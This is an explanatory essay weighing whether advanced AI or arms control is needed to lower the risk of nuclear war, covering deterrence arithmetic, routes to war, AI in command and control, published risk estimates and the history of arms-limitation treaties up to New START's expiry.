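# Whether lowering the risk of nuclear war needs advanced AI or arms control is enough

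## How a nuclear war could start, and where AI enters

Nuclear risk is the yearly probability that some state uses at least one nuclear weapon in war. Since the Cold War, governments have tried to lower it mostly through arms control, which means agreed or reciprocal limits on weapons and their use, along with measures to check and support those limits. More recently, people have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could also lower it by checking treaty compliance more closely, telling real attacks from false alarms, or helping leaders think in a crisis. Some people defend developing advanced AI partly for this reason. Whether they are right depends on how a nuclear war would start, because a tool that makes one path to war less likely may have no effect on others, or may make them more likely.

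Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Russia had 5,420 and the United States 5,042, followed by China (620), France (370), the United Kingdom (225), India (190), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (60). About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were old American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on missiles at high alert. These estimates have become harder to check since the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

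### Deterrence between two states

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it four times out of five. If A fires everything at B's silos, about 20 of B's missiles survive and A has none left. B can then destroy 20 of A's cities. As long as A's leaders believe B would do so, they have no reason to attack. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would find unbearable. The surviving missiles give B a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The size of B's arsenal before the attack matters to deterrence only because it affects how many missiles would survive.

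If both sides now put three warheads on every missile, A can aim two warheads at each of B's silos using only 67 missiles. Each silo survives with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so B keeps about four missiles while A still has 33. Neither state has become more hostile or built another missile, but whoever shoots first now comes out far ahead, and both know it. In a crisis, each has a reason to fire early for fear that the other will. Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. A and B have lost the first part and will probably lose the second, because B's obvious remedy is to build more missiles and A's obvious reply is to do the same.

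B has other options. It can move 20 missiles to submarines that A cannot find, which restores its original ability to retaliate. Or it can adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so B's silos could be empty by then. Launch on warning is cheaper than a submarine fleet, but a mistaken report can start a war. China seems to be moving towards launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, though China still reaffirms its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

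Real planners' calculations are more uncertain than these, because missiles fail, mobile launchers move, and one warhead's explosion can destroy the next warhead as it arrives. This uncertainty helps deterrence, since an attacker who cannot predict how many of the other side's weapons would survive has to fear a large retaliation.

### Four routes to war

In the example, leaders deliberately strike first because they expect to destroy most of what could hit back. To prevent this, each state would need forces that can survive an attack and would need to know that the other has them too. Submarines provide much of this protection today because they are hard to find in large oceans. AI combined with advanced sensors might one day locate them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. A disarming strike would then look more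 tempting. Even secure forces deter only leaders who weigh the consequences. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warned that leaders in authoritarian systems may receive bad data during a nuclear crisis, or act irrationally on good data.

Escalation from a conventional war may be the likeliest route. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats it as much more probable than a nuclear attack that opens a conflict. A losing state might use a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat, or a conventional attack might hit something that the nuclear forces depend on. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The next month Ukrainian drones struck five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. *Nuclear Security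 Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites that attack as a sign of new weaknesses in nuclear forces. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to blind an army could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Technical fixes address escalation from conventional war less directly than they address the other routes. To prevent it, nuclear-armed states would have to avoid wars with one another, or fight them with enough restraint and communication that neither side comes to fear for its survival or its arsenal.

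A false alarm can start a war that nobody wants. Sensors or computers report an attack that is not happening, and a state that relies on launch on warning believes the report and fires. One remedy is to make warnings more reliable. Russia and the United States already require two independent detection methods to confirm an attack before they treat it as real. The other remedy is to remove the need to act within minutes. For example, a state without silo missiles would have far less to lose by waiting to see whether anything lands.

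The last route is an unauthorised or accidental launch, such as one by a rogue officer or through a technical fault. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American command system, describes the "always/never" rule, under which the weapons must always work as ordered and must never work without the president's authorisation. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, that American designers have largely moved away from the liquid-fuelled missiles and sensitive explosives that figured in early accidents, and that procedures now keep any one person from being the only safeguard. Preventing such launches entirely would take locks and procedures that no insider, intruder or fault could get past. But the rule's two requirements conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue crew may also stop a loyal one after an attack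 has destroyed the capital.

These routes interact. A false alarm is far more believable during a conventional war than in peacetime, and fear of a disarming strike is the main reason states keep launch on warning. Nobody knows precisely how the total risk divides among the routes, so greatly reducing the risk from one could lower the total only slightly.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. When a warning comes in, it works as a chain with six links:

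1. Sensors: satellites and radars detect a launch.
2. Assessment: operators judge whether the signals are real and what is under attack.
3. Conference: military commanders and advisers brief the leader.
4. Decision: the leader chooses whether to respond, and how.
5. Order: the choice goes out in a form that launch crews can check.
6. Launch: the crews fire.

The official American list of functions, which Hays takes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, covers the same chain and adds two activities that run alongside it, planning and the day-to-day management of the forces. The American system for carrying out these functions has more than 200 components, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

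States differ in who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports that in India only a Political Council under the prime minister can. In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which would most likely send orders straight to the launch units. Little of this information is official. India's main public document dates from 2003, and most of what outsiders know about China comes from secondary sources.

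### Three meanings of "AI"

People in this debate use "AI" to mean three different things, and a claim that is reasonable about one can be far-fetched about another.

Narrow AI is a system for one task, such as finding missile launchers in radar images. Most such systems rely on machine learning, in which developers give a program many examples and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile, and is meant to reduce false tracks. Such a system is limited because it learns from past data, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. It also depends entirely on the data its sensors supply, so it would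 almost certainly mistake a realistic training tape, like the one behind a 1979 American false alarm, for a real attack.

Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from huge bodies of text and produce text in reply. They are a natural fit for decision support, meaning software that gathers information, interprets it or makes forecasts for a human who decides. Vaddi's example, in the ChinaTalk interview, is an AI that recommends options to a president during a nuclear war, pointing out which targets no longer matter and which are already gone. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that these models sometimes produce false statements that sound completely confident, and that people tend to defer to a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias.

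General AI, which does not exist yet, would match or exceed human experts at nearly all intellectual work. In principle it could do the work at any link of the chain, but much of what people hope or fear from it lies outside the chain, in diplomacy or the invention of new sensors.

| Link | Narrow AI could | Language models could |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Sort missiles from other objects; spot a faulty sensor | Add little |
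| Assessment | Compare a launch's heat signature with known missiles; combine satellite and radar data | Summarise intelligence about the other side's intentions |
| Conference | Track which forces and targets remain | Draft and compare options |
| Decision | Shape the picture in front of the leader | Recommend a course of action |
| Order | Detect intrusions into communications networks | Add little |
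| Launch | Guide the weapon in flight | Add little |

Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House and appeared alongside Vaddi, complained to ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate the proposed restriction as "no AI" anywhere in nuclear command and control. He thinks AI belongs throughout the system and only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. That separation is hard to maintain, because the decision depends on the information that reaches the president. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* imagines a system in which software does everything from reading the raw sensor data to delivering a high-confidence recommendation, and the human who decides has nothing else to go on. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also worry that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough.

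### What militaries do with AI now

Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many command and control systems, but because of secrecy they can only assume how it is used. They assume it is mainly used for supporting work, such as predicting when parts will fail, running training simulators and monitoring forces, and has little part in targeting, launch authority or advice during a crisis.

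Public information from the United States fits that assumption. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, including cybersecurity for nuclear command and control, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and it had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. The known nuclear projects are often modest. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*, from August 2026, describes a plan for a single AI interface to the Minuteman III's maintenance records, which are spread across dozens of disconnected systems. American weapons laboratories also use AI to model how warheads age.

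AI comes closest to the launch decision in early warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Agahi calls the existing American systems semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. Agahi also reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

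US commanders want to make more use of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every critical action. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current modernisation efforts. These are statements of intent, and no public evidence shows that an American president would receive advice from an AI system in a nuclear crisis today.

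The evidence on China and India comes mostly from technical journals, industry and the press. Saalman finds reports of AI in Chinese radars, early-warning aircraft and missile guidance, and in the factories that make India's nuclear-capable missiles. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces, so the reports are better evidence of AI near nuclear weapons than of AI in the chain of command. Official Indian sources add almost nothing, and the Department of Defence Production's 2022 survey of military AI projects does not contain the word "nuclear".

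## What it would mean for AI to be needed, or for arms control to suffice

AI could help at several links of the chain from warning to launch, but that alone would not justify developing advanced AI on nuclear grounds. Someone who defends it on those grounds has to show that it would lower nuclear risk in a way that treaties, hotlines and other non-AI measures cannot. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

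1. Arms control, taken as far as it can go, leaves a substantial risk of nuclear war.
2. AI would remove much of the risk that remains.
3. Nothing less dangerous than AI would remove the same part.
4. The nuclear dangers that AI adds do not cancel the gain.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, though AI might still do some good. Without premise 3, the argument would support AI early warning even where a second radar would work just as well. "AI" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If image-recognition software could remove the remaining risk, that software would be the less dangerous alternative, and premise 3 would be false for more advanced AI. A separate question is whether general AI could do something that neither treaties nor present tools can.

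The rival argument, that arms control is enough, has premises of its own:

- Some stated level of yearly nuclear risk is acceptable.
- A package of arms control measures, without advanced AI, would bring the risk down to that level.
- States can adopt the package and keep to it.
- The package does not raise other nuclear dangers by enough to undo the gain.

If "substantial" in premise 1 means "above the acceptable level", at most one of the two arguments can be right. Both could be wrong, since arms control might leave the risk too high and AI might increase it.

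"Useful", "needed" and "enough" are therefore different claims. A measure is useful if adding it lowers the total risk, including any risk the measure itself creates. In the strict sense, AI is needed if states can reach the acceptable level of risk with it but not without it. Arms control is enough if states can reach that level through arms control alone. In a looser sense, AI is needed if states cannot get the risk as low as possible without it, whether or not that is low enough. The four premises support only this looser claim, because a large reduction in risk may still leave it above the acceptable level.

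In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, argues that the value of AI advice to a president depends on the alternative. After a warning of attack, the president might have a few minutes and a short menu of pre-planned strikes. Software that could work out other options might improve on that, even if an experienced staff with a day to think would do better. This supports premise 2, but it assumes that decision time stays that short. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants the United States and Russia to give up postures that let them launch within minutes, so that leaders have longer to decide. A president with hours and a full staff would gain less from the software.

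Which dangers count under premise 4 depends on whether someone is defending a particular use of AI, such as early warning, or the development of advanced AI as a whole. Ford worries less about AI inside nuclear command than about AI in conventional war, where targeting software might select a command post that also controls nuclear forces. A war could turn nuclear this way even if the AI in the early-warning system worked perfectly. A defender of AI can reply that armies will adopt targeting software whatever anyone decides about early warning. That is a fair reason to ignore targeting software when judging a warning system, but not when judging the development of advanced AI as a whole.

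### How large the risk might be

Both arguments depend on the size of the present risk, which nobody can measure directly because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Researchers have tried to estimate it from past crises, models of how systems fail, and expert opinion.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He rules out 10% a year because the world would then have had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the 66 years from 1955 without a nuclear war. He rules out 0.1% because it implies that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. Those 66 years included one major crisis, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At that rate a thousand years would bring fifteen, and Hellman thinks at least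 one would probably end in nuclear war.

The estimate depends heavily on how dangerous the 1962 crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, if he meant nuclear war, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. Bundy's figure is probably too low, because American leaders did not know then that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. But if Bundy was right, fifteen crises would carry only a 14% chance of war, and Hellman's case against 0.1% would fail.

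*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) considers only false alarms in the United States and Russia. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that must coincide to cause it. A false alarm has to look serious enough to reach the leader, and the leader has to order a launch. Barrett and colleagues gave each step a range of probabilities and ran the calculation 10,000 times. The median probability of a mistaken launch was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%.

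Their counts of American false alarms date from 1977 to 1983, and they assumed that Russian systems behave much like American ones. The leader's decision is even harder to model, because no leader has ever fired on a false warning. For events that have never happened, they used a formula that initially treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If leaders have faced one serious warning and held back, as Russia's did in 1995, a formula of this kind gives an average chance of one in three that they would fire at the next. That seems high, but the model leaves out many other ways the systems could fail.

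*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. A single battlefield explosion would not count, so the risk of any nuclear use must be higher. Very few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, and most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months.

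These estimates are hard to reconcile. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is about as high as Hellman's figure for all causes. Experts who consider the same events disagree even more. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts in three workshops estimated how hypothetical crises that began with 25 deaths would escalate. In one crisis between the United States and China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. At most, all this suggests that the yearly risk is probably between a few hundredths of a percent and a few percent. Over an 85-year life, a yearly risk of 0.05% adds up to about 4%, and a yearly risk of 1% to 57%.

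### How much risk is acceptable

Whether arms control is enough depends on how low the risk of nuclear war has to be. Few people state a figure, but Hellman offers two. One is 1 in 100 million a year, roughly the chance that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction will hit the Earth. The other, from a post for the Federation of American Scientists, is about 0.0005% a year, or one war in 200,000 years. Hellman got it by applying a rule for accidental nuclear explosions to full-scale nuclear war. The rule, from a 1957 report by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, was that accidental explosions should kill no more Americans in an average year than natural disasters do.

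Even the superforecasters' estimate is about a hundred times higher than that. A package of treaties that halved the risk would still fall far short of the Sandia standard, even if an AI system then halved it again. Someone who thinks 0.1% a year is tolerable and trusts the superforecasters could conclude that the world is already safe enough. Someone with the same threshold who trusts the experts would conclude that the present risk is more than twice what it should be.

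Zero risk is not an obvious target either. Ford points out that deterrence works by creating some risk of escalation, so a world with no such risk would have no deterrence. Supporters of complete nuclear disarmament would welcome that, but anyone who thinks deterrence prevents large conventional wars has to accept some nuclear risk.

### What arms control "can" do

Taking arms control "as far as it can go" might mean as far as is technically possible, or as far as governments would actually agree to go. Williams and colleagues asked about six policies:

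| Policy | Median expert's estimate of risk reduction | Median expert's estimate of chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each state of how its systems could cause a mistaken or accidental launch | 20% | 15% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 20% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 6.5% |
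| End of the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 10% |
| Treaty against producing more material for bombs | 9% | 5% |

The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk of a catastrophe. But the chance of getting all six is at most 5%, the chance of getting the least likely one. Multiplying each policy's effect by its chance of adoption and adding up the results gives an expected reduction of about 13%. Even this is an overestimate, because the policies overlap. Their separate effects add up to 94%, compared with 50% for the package. The inputs are medians of widely varying answers, so the 13% is rough, but it is far below 50%.

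If the goal is to halve the risk, then, arms control is enough on the technical reading and far from enough on the political one. Even on the technical reading, though, practical measures can be hard to find. In two of the Carnegie Endowment workshops, the researchers told each participant which step towards all-out war mattered most on the participant's own estimates, and asked for one practical way to make that step less likely. Participants often struggled, especially with the steps that follow the first nuclear explosion. Their difficulty is some evidence for premise 1, even if governments were willing to sign anything.

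The survey is also relevant to premise 4. 78% of the experts thought the AI agreement would lower the risk and none thought it would raise it, so many of them presumably expect AI in nuclear command to be dangerous if its use isn't limited. But these are opinions from 2024, and the survey included no policy that would use AI to make nuclear war less likely.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1.00%, of which 0.30 percentage points come from false alarms, 0.60 from the escalation of conventional wars and 0.10 from everything else. De-alerting, which means lengthening the time needed to launch, cuts the false-alarm risk by 80%, to 0.06 points. The total falls to 0.76%.

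An AI warning system then halves the remaining false-alarm risk, to 0.03%. But suppose it also raises the escalation risk by a tenth, to 0.66%, perhaps because leaders who trust their warning system take more chances in a conventional war. The total is then 0.79%, which is higher than with de-alerting alone.

| | False alarms | Escalation | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
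| De-alerting only | 0.06% | 0.60% | 0.10% | 0.76% |
| AI warning only | 0.15% | 0.66% | 0.10% | 0.91% |
| Both | 0.03% | 0.66% | 0.10% | 0.79% |

Without de-alerting, the same AI system would have lowered the total from 1.00% to 0.91%. The system adds 0.06 points of escalation risk either way, but de-alerting leaves much less false-alarm risk for it to remove. So whether the AI system is useful depends on what states have already done.

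To find the break-even point, let F be the false-alarm risk when the AI system arrives, E the escalation risk, c the share of F that the system removes, and r the proportion by which it raises E. The system lowers the total risk only if rE < cF, or r < cF/E. After de-alerting, this limit on r is 0.5 × 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.05, so a 5% rise in escalation risk cancels the benefit. Without de-alerting, it would take a 25% rise.

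The formula depends only on the ratio between the two risks, so nobody has to know the total. But estimates of the ratio also differ. Williams and colleagues' median expert gave a 1.3% chance of a nuclear explosion through a mistaken launch before 2030, and a 1.0% chance of a deliberate one. The superforecasters' medians were 0.1% and 0.5%. If deliberate use is a rough proxy for escalation, the break-even rise after the same de-alerting would be 13% on the experts' figures and 2% on the superforecasters'.

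The same test applies to de-alerting. In the example it saves 0.24 points, so a 40% rise in escalation risk would cancel its benefit. Barrett and colleagues found that part-time de-alerting by both sides would roughly halve the risk in their model. They also warn that a first strike might look more attractive if one state learned to detect the other's lowered alert before the other could do the same, which could offset the benefit.

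The verdict in the example also changes with the acceptable level and with what states "can" do, even if no ordinary improvement in radars or satellites would match the AI system:

| Acceptable yearly risk | If states can de-alert | If states cannot de-alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95% | De-alerting is enough | AI warning is needed |
| 0.80% | De-alerting is enough | Neither argument succeeds |
| 0.50% | Neither argument succeeds | Neither argument succeeds |

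### Two hard cases

Anyone deciding what to build or fund should base the decision on what governments will actually do. Suppose a treaty would bring nuclear risk down to an acceptable level, but no government will sign it. A critic of AI can fairly say that arms control is technically enough and that only political will is lacking, but the treaty won't reduce the risk if no government signs it.

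AI should be held to the same standard as a treaty and judged by how governments would really treat it, not by how its designers imagine it. The generals who would rely on an AI system have to accept it, and in some uses a rival state does too. This may be easier than getting a treaty accepted, since a country can install better warning software without anyone else's consent. Political obstacles can also shift. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study thought that a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of the reviews of nuclear systems from 15% to 30%. A government that refuses to sign a treaty is also in a poor position to argue that it needs AI because the treaty is impossible.

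Suppose that software can count a country's mobile missiles reliably, but only if the country agrees by treaty to bring them into the open at set times for satellites to photograph. Without the treaty, the software removes no risk. If states would sign the treaty even without the software, arms control may be enough, and the software useful but not needed. If they would refuse to sign without the software because they could not otherwise catch cheating, then both are needed and neither is enough alone. In that case, crediting the whole gain to AI would be wrong, because removing the treaty would also lose all of it.

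One could avoid this conclusion by counting the software as part of arms control, since arms control includes the means of checking compliance. But arms control would then be "enough" only because it included AI, and the question is meaningful only if "enough" means enough without advanced AI. The software in this case is narrow AI, however, so even a treaty that could not work without it would give no reason to build general AI.

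## Treaties that limit arsenals: what they achieved and why they lapsed

For half a century, arms control mainly took the form of treaties that capped how many weapons each side could have. No such treaty has bound the United States and Russia since February 2026. Whether arms control could be enough depends partly on how much these treaties lowered nuclear risk, and partly on whether governments could overcome the problems that ended them.

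### How a limit could lower the risk

A limit can reduce the fear of a first strike. In the earlier example of states A and B, a treaty allowing only one warhead per silo missile would raise the number of B's missiles expected to survive an attack from four back to 20. A deliberate first strike would then be less tempting. False alarms would also be less dangerous, because B could more safely wait before launching. In a conventional war, B would have less reason to use its weapons early for fear of losing them.

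Limits can also slow an arms race. A country has less need for more missiles if it knows its rival isn't building any. This does little in any single crisis, but over the years it keeps both sides from reaching a point where striking first would be an advantage. Treaties also make forces more predictable. When each side declares what it has and lets the other check, planners don't have to assume the worst, and a routine missile movement looks less like preparation for an attack. This reduces the risk of both deliberate first strikes and false alarms.

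Having fewer weapons lowers the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. If every weapon carries the same small chance of such a launch, halving the number of weapons roughly halves the total risk of one. Removing short-range weapons from front-line units also helps prevent escalation, since a commander who is losing a battle cannot use weapons stored hundreds of kilometres away.

Finally, a war with fewer weapons would probably kill fewer people. A treaty could save hundreds of millions of lives if war came. But a lower death toll would not affect the four routes to war, so the yearly probability of nuclear use could remain unchanged.

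### From SALT to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. Global Zero's *From SALT to START* recounts that they led in 1972 to an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles and to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Without such limits, a state that could shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived its first strike would have less reason to fear retaliation, and its rival would want more missiles to compensate.

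The Interim Agreement limited missiles but not warheads, according to a comparison table by the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group. Both sides kept adding warheads to their missiles, the same change that made A and B less safe. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited missiles with multiple warheads, but the United States never ratified it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Some could have reached their targets much sooner than an intercontinental missile, so removing them gave leaders more time to judge whether a warning was real.

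The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) and its successors cut long-range forces. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) was the loosest of them. According to the Arms Control Association, SORT did not require either side to destroy missiles or warheads, and a warhead moved into storage no longer counted toward the limit.

| Treaty | Dates | Main limits for each side | What happened |
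|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Signed 1972 | Existing number of missile launchers | Warhead numbers kept rising |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Few missile defences | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II | Signed 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers, later 2,250; 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads | Never entered into force |
| INF | 1987–2019 | No intermediate-range ground-launched missiles | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
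| START I | Signed 1991, expired 2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Both sides met the limits |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | 1,700–2,200 deployed warheads | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Both sides met the limits; the treaty expired |

The SALT II limits come from TASS, the Russian state news agency, and the SORT limits from the Nuclear Museum. New START also capped launchers at 800, including those not in use. In March 2023 the United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), puts American deployed strategic warheads higher, at 1,670 in 2026, because it includes weapons stored at bomber bases, while New START counted each bomber as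 one warhead however many it could carry.

### Whether the treaties caused the cuts

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026. Government officials often credit arms control agreements, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the reduction came in the 1990s.

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. START I did not enter into force until December 1994, so it is hard to credit the treaties with that reduction. START I, SORT and New START limited the warheads on missiles and bombers in service but did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and each government decided what to do with the rest.

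Much of the early reduction followed pledges made outside any treaty. On 27 September 1991, as the Soviet Union was coming apart, President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and challenged Moscow to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships. These pledges led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons, according to the NTI, equivalent to nearly 30% of the total reduction since 1986. Neither side had a legal obligation or a way to verify what the other did. Bush also ordered American bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) reports that by the end of the day after his announcement, none was on alert for the first time in over 30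 years.

One could argue that the end of the Cold War produced both the treaties and the cuts, since Moscow no longer had the same enemy or the money to maintain its old arsenal. Critics of New START similarly thought Russia would probably have reduced its forces even without the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020).

Defenders of treaties can reply that some important negotiations began before relations were good. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in 1986 amid what the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) calls "enormous geopolitical tension". Their meeting led to high-level talks and then to the INF Treaty, two years before the Berlin Wall fell. Negotiation may therefore have helped improve relations as well as benefited from them. Bush's announcement also came about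 two months after START I was signed, when each government already knew roughly what to expect of the other's long-range forces.

Treaties can also keep arsenals limited after relations turn bad. In March 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the United States declared forces that were still below the New START limits. If treaties merely reflected good relations, the United States might have built up its forces by then. The evidence is weak, though, because large nuclear programmes take many years, and both countries' programmes were running late.

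The period after New START offers a better, though still imperfect, test of the treaty's effect. SIPRI expects Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads in the coming years, with Russia loading more onto each modernised missile and the United States refilling launchers left empty under the treaty. But China's build-up gives the United States a separate reason to expand, so even a large increase would not show how much the treaty had limited deployment.

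On this evidence, the treaties probably account for only a small part of the fall in total warheads. There is a better case that they restrained deployed long-range forces, particularly during New START's last years. The 1991 pledges are evidence against the need for treaties, but not against arms control, which also includes such reciprocal steps. A study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) argues that unilateral initiatives could again revive arms control when trust is low, since a government can carry them out quickly. However, they usually lack cooperative monitoring, so the other side may never be sure what that government did.

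### Why fewer weapons may not mean less risk

Even if treaties caused the whole 83% reduction in warheads, they did not necessarily make war 83% less likely. India and Pakistan have fewer than 200 warheads each, and they fought in May 2025. The number of warheads also has little to do with how quickly leaders must decide whether to launch. More than 2,000 warheads are still on high alert after the cuts, and none of these treaties required either side to slow its launch procedures.

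Small arsenals can even be more vulnerable than large ones. Suppose again that A and B have one warhead on each silo missile, and that each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. If each side has 100 missiles, A has practically no chance of destroying all of B's. If each has ten, about two of B's should survive, but there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none does, and a reckless leader might take that gamble.

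How a treaty distributes warheads matters as much as the total. Suppose it allows states A and B 100 warheads each, and both put three on each of 33 missiles. A can aim two warheads at every one of B's silos using 22 missiles, leaving B with one or two missiles on average and a 26% chance of having none. A would still have 11 missiles. If each side had 100 single-warhead missiles instead, an attack would leave B with 20. A treaty that shrinks arsenals can therefore raise the risk of a first strike unless it also favours single-warhead missiles or forces that the enemy cannot find.

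Some people would also argue that deep cuts could make leaders less careful, because a smaller war is easier to contemplate. There is little evidence either way. Cuts from tens of thousands of warheads to a few thousand probably changed leaders' calculations very little, because the remaining weapons could still destroy both countries. The more likely benefits of cuts of that size are fewer accidents and less destruction if war occurs. The risks in the ten-missile example would matter only if the two largest powers cut far below their present levels.

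### The end of New START

New START was due to last ten years, and the parties could extend it by at most five, according to Atomic Archive's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) (2010)*. In 2021 they extended it by the full five years, so by 2026 they needed either a new treaty or an informal promise to keep the old limits.

Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin had planned to discuss arms control in August 2025, but their meeting ended before they got to it. Weeks later Putin proposed that both sides keep respecting the treaty's central limits after it expired, to leave time for talks. The United States did not accept. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in October 2026 that Trump had failed to respond, and in December that Trump had turned the offer down. When the treaty expired in February, the administration called for talks that would include China.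 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's build-up as key reasons efforts to extend the limits failed.

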